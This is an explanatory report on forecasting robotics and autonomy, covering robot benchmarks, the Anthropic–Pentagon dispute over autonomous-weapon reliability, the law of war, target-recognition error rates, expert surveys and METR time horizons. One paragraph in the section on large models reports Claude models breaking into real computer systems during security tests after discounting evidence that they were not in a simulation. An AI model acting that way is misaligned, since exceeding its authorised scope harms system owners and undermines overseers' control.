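The results of late 2026 have made Levine's date more plausible, although data from working robots, the reason he gave, does not seem to have been the main cause. According to Playground, most of the recent jump on robot benchmarks came from general language models, while specialised robot models continued to improve at their slower rate. But 2030 still looks too early for a robot that can run a whole household, because the best system finishes one in ten of the hardest benchmark tasks, and long chores require a robot either to perform each step almost perfectly or to recover very well from mistakes.

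### Whether AI will speed up robotics research

Better language models could bring the dates forward even if they never control a robot directly. Google used Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated copies of real scenes and generate thousands of variations for a robot to practise in. Argon also analysed videos of failed attempts, suggested why they failed, and tested corrections in simulation and on real robots, according to 智东西. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra in similar ways. If this works well, developers could narrow the data gap before they have a large fleet of robots.

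Playground, which sells robot evaluations, measures progress by the odds that the best system outscores a fixed older model. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, but about every five weeks from September to November 2026. Playground calculates that if the faster pace lasted another year, the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo tasks, up from one in ten. At the older pace, it would finish about a quarter.

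Fewer failed attempts would by themselves reduce the cost and time per completed task. A completed task now takes 30 minutes and costs $115 because the model needs about ten attempts, each taking roughly three minutes and costing roughly $12. If nine in ten attempts succeeded, one would usually be enough. But three months is a very short period for projecting a year ahead, and the jump came largely from two models released eight days apart.

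Rivière and Denain note that simulation carries over to the real world more reliably for navigation than for handling objects, where contact forces matter. AI may help engineers design better hands and touch sensors, but factories still have to build them. US policy may also restrict supply. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, and many of the robots that could run Google's software come from China.

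Developers also have to test real robots' reliability in real time. Showing a success rate of 99.98 per cent per step, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 15,000 consecutive successes. XDOF's six workstations can run 480 trials a day, so they would need about a month, and would have to repeat the test after each major software update, but 60 workstations could finish it in about three days.

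## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over reliability

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argued in public about whether AI was reliable enough to operate a weapon. The Pentagon already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but Anthropic's contracts had never covered fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and threatened to drop Anthropic as a supplier if the company refused.

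### What the two sides claimed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Pentagon's other official name), he wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was about timing rather than principle. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, and thought fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he gave no failure rate, test or date, so nobody can work out when his objection would stop applying. Companies rarely tell a customer that their product isn't good enough, so Anthropic's admission deserves some weight, although the company also benefits commercially from a reputation for caution.

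He added that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops. This is a separate objection, because a weapon might recognise trucks almost perfectly and still be bad at deciding which to attack.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department did not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement" and was only asking to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". He said no company would dictate how the Pentagon made operational decisions. His reply, as quoted in NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*, didn't address whether Claude was reliable enough.

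The Pentagon was worried that a supplier could switch off a weapon, which would also make it unreliable. In its June memorandum the White House ordered that no company should be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. The worry is reasonable, but addressing it would not change how often the weapon hits the wrong target.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in part that the decision conflicts with a California court's ruling on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November,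 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, but the appeals ruling stands for now.

### What American policy requires

"All lawful purposes" could include fully autonomous weapons, because Pentagon policy neither bans them nor requires a human in the loop. Before the policy was revised in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reported that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in it. The 2023 directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

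Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. The NOTUS article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may well be American practice, but a commander could abandon it without breaking the directive.

The directive's main safeguard is senior review. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles are exempt, but only if they don't target people.

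It is hard to tell how well the review works. No weapon had needed it by March 2019, and the Pentagon would not discuss later cases with DefenseScoop (2023). Congress has since required notification of waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

A Department of Defense directive requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also keep to the area and time its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. The directive requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but does not set any itself.

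The June memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including conditions the designers did not intend. A weapon needs both, because one that works perfectly on a test range in Nevada may be reliable but not at all robust. The memorandum also ordered an update to the directive, due by 3 September 2026, so the directive's 2023 wording may not last.

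### Large models and narrow recognisers

Amodei and Parnell were arguing about large general models such as Claude. Whether these models can run a weapon is a separate question from whether a small program trained to recognise a few kinds of object can do so.

Even a large model that never made a mistake would be too big and too slow to run on board a small drone. The weapons that have come closest to full autonomy use much simpler software. The Harpy only has to distinguish enemy radar signals from friendly ones, and the Russian drone in the July 2026 strike apparently had a short list of objects to look for. So even if Amodei was entirely right about Claude, armies could still have used fully autonomous weapons that summer.

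Large models are more likely to help choose targets before a weapon is launched. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. Early in that war, the United States also struck a girls' school by mistake, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. NOTUS doesn't establish that Claude chose the school. A camera that recognised the building perfectly would not have prevented the mistake, because the building was on the target list.

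Large models can also fail in stranger ways than recognition systems. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence to the contrary. These incidents don't establish a failure rate, and hacking is a different task from selecting targets, but a weapon that ignored signs that its instructions were out of date would be dangerous in a similar way.

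### What the law of war asks of an attacker

The Pentagon promised to keep to lawful uses, so the law of war is a fair standard for its weapons. The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its three basic duties.

*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objects. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers are protected once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. An object is military if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time, so a bridge can be a lawful target one day and an unlawful one a few days later.

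*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precaution* requires taking all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, including calling off the attack if the facts change.

| Duty | Mostly recognition | Mostly judgement about context |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is this a tank? Is that person holding a rifle? | Is the person with the rifle a fighter, a policeman or a farmer? |
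| Proportionality | How many people are within the blast radius? | Is destroying this target worth that risk today? |
| Precaution | Has anyone walked into view since launch? | Would another weapon, hour or target do as well? |

Better cameras and more training data should help with the middle column, but they will help much less with the last one, where the answer often isn't in the image. Software can estimate how many people a blast would kill, but there is no agreed formula for weighing those deaths against the military value of destroying a radar. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information, and reasonable commanders can disagree.

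A commander can make some of these judgements before launch. If a drone may hunt tanks only within a small area of empty desert for the next half-hour, the commander has already judged that no civilians are there. But such judgements can go out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm sent after a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now search for them one by one. The commander could decide this if the link to the drones still worked, but if it is jammed, the drones have to abandon the attack or act on the old decision.

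### Why 95 per cent accuracy can mean half the targets are civilian

Even recognising military vehicles is harder than it looks from accuracy figures. Suppose a recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time on both military and civilian vehicles, and one vehicle in twenty on a road is military. Of 2,000 vehicles, 100 are military and 1,900 are civilian. The recogniser correctly marks 95 of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 95 of the civilian ones, so half the vehicles it marks for attack are civilian.

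In general, if a share *b* of vehicles is military, the recogniser marks a share *s* of those, and it wrongly marks a share *f* of civilian vehicles, then the proportion of marked vehicles that are really military is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *s* at 95 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent, this is 50 per cent on the road above. For the same program on a stretch of front where 19 vehicles in 20 are military, it would be about 99.7 per cent. Any claim that a recogniser is reliable should therefore specify the mix of objects it will meet. The reported Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar was easier than the road because a larger share of the objects there were military.

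The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 2,000 for 99 in 100 marked vehicles on the civilian road to be military. Looking twice would help if the two looks were independent: 95 per cent of the vehicles marked both times would be military. But the looks are seldom independent, because a farm lorry that resembles an army truck in one frame will probably resemble it in the next.

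During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board's 2005 review of the Patriot counted 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and nine enemy missile attacks. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every attack, even a very low error rate was likely to result in deaths.

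### Whether machines could follow the law better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks machines could eventually do better than soldiers. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure. It also has no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.

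Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, who often fall short of the law. He cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About 10 per cent admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

He also proposed a mechanism he called an *ethical governor*. Whenever the robot's software proposes an attack, the governor compares it with a stored list of prohibitions and orders. It allows the attack only if an order requires it and no prohibition applies. It then looks for the weapon and aiming point that would do least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if the expected harm is still too great. The weakness is that the governor depends on the recogniser. If the recogniser mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the governor will apply its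 rules as if the bus were a troop carrier.

Noel Sharkey, a University of Sheffield roboticist who helped found the campaign against autonomous weapons, made the opposing case in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. He pointed out that a few marks on a road sign can make a self-driving car ignore it, and that an enemy could use similar tricks to make a weapon mistake a hot dog stand for a tank. He also expects opposing weapons to interact unpredictably, because each army will keep its algorithms secret. A similar interaction between two booksellers' pricing programs in 2011 raised the price of a book about flies to more than $23 million before anyone noticed.

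Sharkey's best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of American nuclear missiles was false. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket engines. Sharkey argues that an autonomous system would have fired, and that people need at least a minute to weigh such a decision. But a drone pilot chasing a moving truck may not have a minute either, so this argument also counts against many attacks that people approve.

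His argument about deception is stronger, and the tyres that Russians laid on their aircraft support it. Arkin could answer that a robot should hold fire whenever its confidence is too low. That would protect civilians, but the enemy could then disable the weapon by using deception to keep its confidence low, and an army might respond by lowering the level required to fire.

Human Rights Watch focuses on whether machines can understand context. In *Losing Humanity* it describes a mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would probably understand the scene, but a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. A large model that can interpret images might now understand this scene, so the example is weaker than it was in 2012. The broader worry remains, because the model would also have to be right about countless scenes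 it had not been prepared for. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the revised American directive did not adequately address the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks.

Some of these objections don't depend on reliability. If it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, or if nobody can fairly be punished for its mistakes, a lower error rate doesn't resolve the problem. On reliability alone, Arkin's view seems right for some narrow tasks, such as attacking warships or radars far from civilians. Sharkey and Human Rights Watch have the better case for towns, where the task is mostly judging people.

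Arkin's comparison also overstates the robot's advantage. Not fearing for its life gives a robot less of an edge over a drone pilot, who is already safe in a bunker, than over a frightened infantryman. A thousand copies of one program may also all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary.

### A test that could decide it

The obvious test is to give machines and soldiers the same scenes, with the same information and time, and count wrongful attacks by each. The scenes need a realistic share of civilians. An opposing team should be free to use decoys, camouflage and false signals, and the weapon's makers should not see these tricks in advance.

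Such a test of recognition would take little effort compared with testing driverless cars. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 2,000 takes about 6,000 civilian vehicles with no false alarms. A drone could film that many in a few days on a busy road. The result would hold only until the enemy changed its methods, so the army would have to keep repeating the test.

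Context is harder to score because there may be no agreed right answer. Evaluators could ask several panels of military lawyers and commanders to judge each case separately, and use only the cases on which nearly all of them agree. A machine that did badly on those easy cases would clearly be unfit, but doing well would not show that it could handle the doubtful ones, where people most want human judgement.

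Little of this evidence is public. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that human analysts in one American corps identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time. Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition system, was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are nearly three years old and probably understate what such systems can do now. They also don't show how often Maven mistook something harmless for a tank.

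The White House gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI, to be published "where appropriate". The Senate's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon keep records of how weapons select targets and a central register of failures and near misses. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that the weapons work against enemies who adapt.

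Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. The armed forces have good reason to avoid weapons that miss or attack their own side, but less reason to measure mistakes that harm civilians, which are also harder to count.

The Pentagon wants to use more of these machines quickly. It wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its latest budget request would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds.

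## Surveys, prediction markets and trend lines as forecasts

Most dated forecasts about robots have come from individuals, many of whom had a product to sell or a campaign to run. Researchers have tried to do better by surveying many experts, pooling the estimates of people who compete to forecast well, and extending measured trends. These methods have produced dates for developments ranging from armed drones to robots that fold laundry, and some of those dates have passed.

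### Thirty experts and twelve military technologies

In autumn 2021, the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg surveyed 30 experts about twelve emerging military technologies, including hypersonic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and several uses of AI. Each expert rated at least five of the technologies on the nine-step technology readiness level (TRL) scale, with separate scores for the United States, Russia and China in 2021, 2030 and 2040 (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022, *Negative Multiplicity*). The researchers treated levels 7 (a working prototype in the field) to 9 as the deployment stage.

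The category closest to autonomous weapons was "AI for weapons and effects". It covered AI that watches, captures, disables or strikes people and objects, in settings from ship-to-ship combat to fighting insurgents in a city. It also included software that only helps a person choose targets, so the category was much broader than fully autonomous weapons.

The experts expected AI for weapons to be deployable in all three countries by 2040. But they expected the same of the other eleven technologies (or "most" of them, according to one passage), and of half of the twelve by 2030. Favaro, Renic and Kühn list AI for cyber operations among the high-impact technologies most deployable in 2021, and add laser-type and hypersonic weapons for 2030. AI for weapons is on neither list, which suggests that the experts thought it would take longer.

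Their reasons were mainly technical, including the difficulty of getting suitable training data, unreliable learning algorithms, complicated surroundings and enemy countermeasures. Several doubted that such weapons would ever perform as well as their advocates hoped. All these problems later appeared in Ukraine, but armies used the weapons anyway.

It is suspicious that the forecasts have twelve technologies as different as quantum sensors and engineered microbes all maturing by 2040, the last year on the form. Favaro and colleagues warn that 2040 may have acted as an *anchor*, a reference point that pulls people's estimates towards it. If the form had ended in 2050, some of the answers might have been later. Giving half the experts a form with a different final year would have tested this easily.

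The experts also disagreed more about the present than about the future. For almost every technology, their scores varied more for 2021 than for later years, and for AI in cyber operations they agreed exactly on the scores for 2030 and 2040. This is probably because the scale stops at nine. When most experts expect a technology to have matured by a given year, their scores cluster near the top, even if they disagree by ten years about when it will mature. Their agreement about 2040 is therefore weak evidence that they were right.

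If Ukrainian investigators are right about the strike of July 2026, a weapon of this kind had worked in combat by then, so it had reached at least level 7 some 14 years before the deadline. This is only a small success for the survey, because "deployable by 2040" would have been equally correct if the first such weapon had appeared in 2039. The result is also hard to score because the category included both ships at sea and crowded cities, and AI weapons are much closer to working dependably at sea than in cities.

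### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers have included more people but have usually concerned a vaguer event. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent.

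Many professions involve manual work, so the definition seems to require very capable robots. But only 4 per cent of respondents picked robotics as one of the fields likely to contribute most, while 35 per cent picked "embodied systems". Some respondents may have been thinking mainly of office work.

The average date for a 50 per cent chance was 2081, four decades later than the median, because a few people chose very distant years and nobody could balance them by choosing a year in the past. Anyone comparing surveys should therefore check that both figures are medians.

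Müller and Bostrom also mention that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years in the future, no matter when they are made. The forecast of 20 to 30 years from weapons experts whom Human Rights Watch cited in 2012 fits this pattern, but later surveys fit it less well. In a 2022 survey, the median forecast for machines that could beat people at every task was 38 years away. In a survey a year later, it was 24 years away.

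The 2023 survey was the largest of its kind, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. The 2022 median had been 2060. The questions were nearly identical in both years, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so a change of wording can't explain the shift. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a more likely cause.

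Wording had an even larger effect within the 2023 survey. Its organisers also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for all tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, attributes the gap to the occupations question requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation is doubtful, because the question was about feasibility and respondents were supposed to ignore adoption. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every job. The two medians therefore can't both be right.

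One explanation is that "every task" may make people think of tests and puzzles, while "every occupation" makes them think of plumbers, nurses and surgeons. If so, the later date may reflect researchers' views on automating physical work, though the questions were not designed to measure that.

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. One group might give the year in which an event becomes 50 per cent likely, while another gives the chance that it will happen within 20 years. The answers should be consistent, but the second form usually leads to later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing can move a date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of the event stays the same.

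### Laundry, lorries and theorems

The researchers also forecast particular tasks, and those forecasts are easier to check. In the first survey of the same series, in 2016, the median forecasts were around 2022 for a robot folding laundry, 2027 for driving a lorry and 2053 for working as a surgeon.

The laundry item required a robot to fold both as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. Physical Intelligence's robot came close on quality for T-shirts and shorts. Robots fall further short on speed. DYNA's robot took about 100 seconds to fold each napkin, and a person would need only a few. On this evidence, the laundry forecast was at least four years too early.

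The same researchers were too cautious about software. In 2023 they gave at least a 50 per cent chance that AI could build a payment-processing website or fine-tune a language model by 2028, and coding agents can already do both.

The most recent survey in the series dates from December 2024, although its organisers posted the results only in September 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median forecast among more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Researchers were therefore far too pessimistic about AI's progress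 in mathematics, even though they had been too optimistic about when robots would fold clothes.

### A robot for under $20,000

Forecasting platforms update much more often than surveys. On Metaculus, anyone can estimate the probability of a future event, and the site combines the estimates. Its users compete for accuracy scores and don't buy or sell bets, so it isn't a prediction market, although people often call it one.

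The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video cost less than $20,000?* had a forecast probability of 74 per cent in July 2026, with 112 forecasters. For the answer to be yes, a single robot must meet every condition in the question.

The price condition and the learning condition measure different kinds of progress. Chinese mass production, which forecasters on the site cite as a reason for confidence, can make robots cheaper without enabling them to learn anything new. If a robot learned very well from video but cost $50,000, the answer would still be no. The 1X Neo costs $20,000, which is one dollar too much to meet the price condition, regardless of its abilities.

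If *C* means that a suitable robot is capable enough and *P* that it is cheap enough, the forecast is for both:

Pr(*C* and *P*) = Pr(*C*) × Pr(*P*, given *C*) = 0.74

The 74 per cent forecast is consistent with an 80 per cent chance of capability and a 92.5 per cent chance that a capable robot will be cheap. But a 95 per cent chance of capability and a 78 per cent chance of a low price would give almost the same figure. The forecast therefore implies only that the probability of capability should be at least 74 per cent. If no such robot exists by 2030, that result alone won't show whether the obstacle was capability or price.

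The capability condition is also fairly weak. It requires a robot that can learn from video, but sets no standard for how well the robot must then do the task and no limit on how often a person may step in. A robot that watched someone wipe a table and then managed it half the time might count. One reason for doubt on Metaculus is that complex tasks still require human remote control, but the headline question doesn't exclude remote control either.

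Other Metaculus questions include a robotics test with no price limit. According to Sarma and colleagues, the site's forecasts for general AI have moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the terms include robotics. The best-known of these questions requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, which is a test of capability regardless of cost. But the same system must also pass tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, so the forecast is for the date when one system can pass all the tests.

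A better question for forecasting full autonomy would leave out the price, specify a set of chores, a number of unfamiliar homes and a success rate, and rule out remote operators. It would cost more to settle because somebody would have to run the test.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The most influential trend line in AI comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed human experts on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded the times of those who succeeded. They then gave AI models the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

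To find that length, the researchers fit a curve to each model's results. If the model's horizon is *h* and a task takes a person time *t*, its chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(*h*/*t*)))

The probability of success is 50 per cent when *t* equals *h*, and β measures how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. β averaged about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

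A 50 per cent horizon makes a model sound more dependable than it is. With β at 0.6, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about five times shorter than its horizon, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks about 200 times shorter. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about eight minutes. The 99 per cent estimate extrapolates the curve far beyond the data, but it shows why a software horizon doesn't by itself mean that a robot can work unattended.

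From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR (2026) confirmed this rate after revising its tasks. Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

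The speed of the trend is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger human testers, an untested possibility that could change the doubling time too.

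Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of a rapid improvement may come from passing through a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

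The trend is also weaker evidence about work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Another limitation is that the human completion times come from people new to the job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them with a new hire or a remote contractor, who would take much longer than someone who knew the project.

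### Forecasting the trend itself

Even people who follow the trend closely have found it hard to forecast. In January 2026 the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative.

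That may have been premature, because one striking result is not much reason to revise a forecast. The March estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's original guess, although the tasks have changed, so the comparison is rough.

Panels of forecasters have predicted slower progress than the trend. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey on when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting contests, said 2028.

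A 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80 per cent horizon of about 5.4 hours. Reaching eight hours from there takes a little over half a doubling, which is two months at the current pace or four at the old one. At either pace, the trend points to early 2027. The trend could stall, but it would have to stall for about three years to match the experts' median forecast.

### Driving and other kinds of work

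METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends outside METR's own software tasks. It found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for programming, mathematics and science questions, doubling every two to six months. On tasks where a model has to use a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast, which put them roughly two years behind.

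Progress in driving was much slower, with Tesla's driver-assistance system improving by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. For driving, METR used the average time between failures, a form of the intervention rate, so it didn't need to sort journeys into easy and hard ones. If failures occur at a constant rate, a car has a 50 per cent chance of driving without one for about 0.69 times that average.

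METR's driving figure dates from July 2025 and comes from one company's cars, which relied mainly on cameras and had a person supervising them. It may be a poor guide to Waymo's cars and a worse one to kitchen robots. Still, driving is the only physical task for which METR reports a doubling time, and it was several times longer than those for software.

A time horizon may not make sense for robot hands. The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. METR found that this doesn't hold for questions about videos, where a model did almost as well on hour-long films as on short clips. It probably doesn't hold for many manual tasks either. Gemini Robotics 2 was far worse at screwing in a light bulb than at unscrewing one, though the two tasks take a person about the same time. METR wanted task-by-task results from RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks,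 to test the relationship.

The average time between rescues avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on how long a person would take.

### One projection, two doubling times

Suppose that in December 2026 a household robot needs a person's help once an hour. If the time between rescues doubles every *D* months, it will reach a target of *T* hours after

*D* × log₂(*T*) months

A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work, and the robot needs almost exactly ten doublings to get there from one hour. That takes three years at METR's latest software pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, and more than 16 years at the driving pace of one every 20 months.

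| One rescue every | Doublings needed | If doubling takes 3.6 months | If doubling takes 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 3.3 | December 2027 | Mid-2032 |
| 100 hours | 6.6 | December 2028 | Early 2038 |
| 1,000 hours | 10.0 | December 2029 | Mid-2043 |

Changing only the doubling time moves the last date by more than 13 years. With the older doubling time for software, about seven months, that date would be 2032.

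An error in the starting point matters much less. If the robot actually needs help every 26 minutes rather than every hour, a 2.3-fold error, it needs 1.2 more doublings. That adds about four months at the software pace and two years at the driving pace. A forecaster with a limited budget should therefore measure the same robot's intervention rate several times over a year or two, and worry less about measuring today's rate precisely.

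Nobody yet knows which column is closer to the truth for household robots. The recent jump in robot benchmarks came mostly from general language models, which is some reason to favour the faster column. But Playground's five-week doubling can't be used in this formula, because it refers to the odds of beating an older model. A robot that succeeds more often at short test tasks may still get stuck in the same place every day.

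Both columns also assume steady exponential progress. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but AI companies had worked hard on most of the fields it studied. The last few doublings may also be the most difficult, because the failures that remain by then are rare.

### How accurate earlier forecasts were

In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, checked forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Favaro and colleagues summarise Kott and Perconti's review as finding that the forecasts were relatively accurate overall. Forecasts were more accurate for technologies with mainly physical effects than for those that gather and process information.

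This doesn't mean that robots are easy to forecast. An attack drone is a physical machine, but the hard part of making it autonomous was recognising targets, not building airframes, batteries or explosives. Target recognition belongs in the category with less accurate forecasts. The same is true of driverless cars, which had working wheels and brakes from the start. Household robots are harder to classify because they lack good hands and touch sensors as well as good software.

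Michael O'Hanlon, of the Brookings Institution, made a forecast of the same kind in 2000. He considered 29 areas of military technology and expected revolutionary change by 2020 in only two, computer hardware and software. When he checked in 2018, most of his estimates had turned out right. But he was forecasting how much each field would change, which is easier than predicting the year in which a particular machine will work.

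Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of them and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Todd had expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

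The forecasters underestimated how well AI would do in tests, but they were much more accurate on slower-moving questions about the economy. Most expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there have been none.

Eighteen months is a short period, and Todd's examples come mostly from mathematics, programming and revenue. Todd also reports having forecast too slow a pace because it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last. Todd's forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Choosing between the old and new trends is much like choosing between the columns in the table.

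### Why software came early and cars came late

Company forecasts for driverless cars were usually too early, and one obvious explanation is that the forecasters had something to sell. Todd's findings allow a rough check of this, because AI executives have at least as much to sell. Things they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long as promised. Sergey Brin's five years for driverless cars became about nine, or 1.8 times as long. Chris Urmson's four years have become eleven, already about 2.8 times as long, and nobody can yet buy the car he described.

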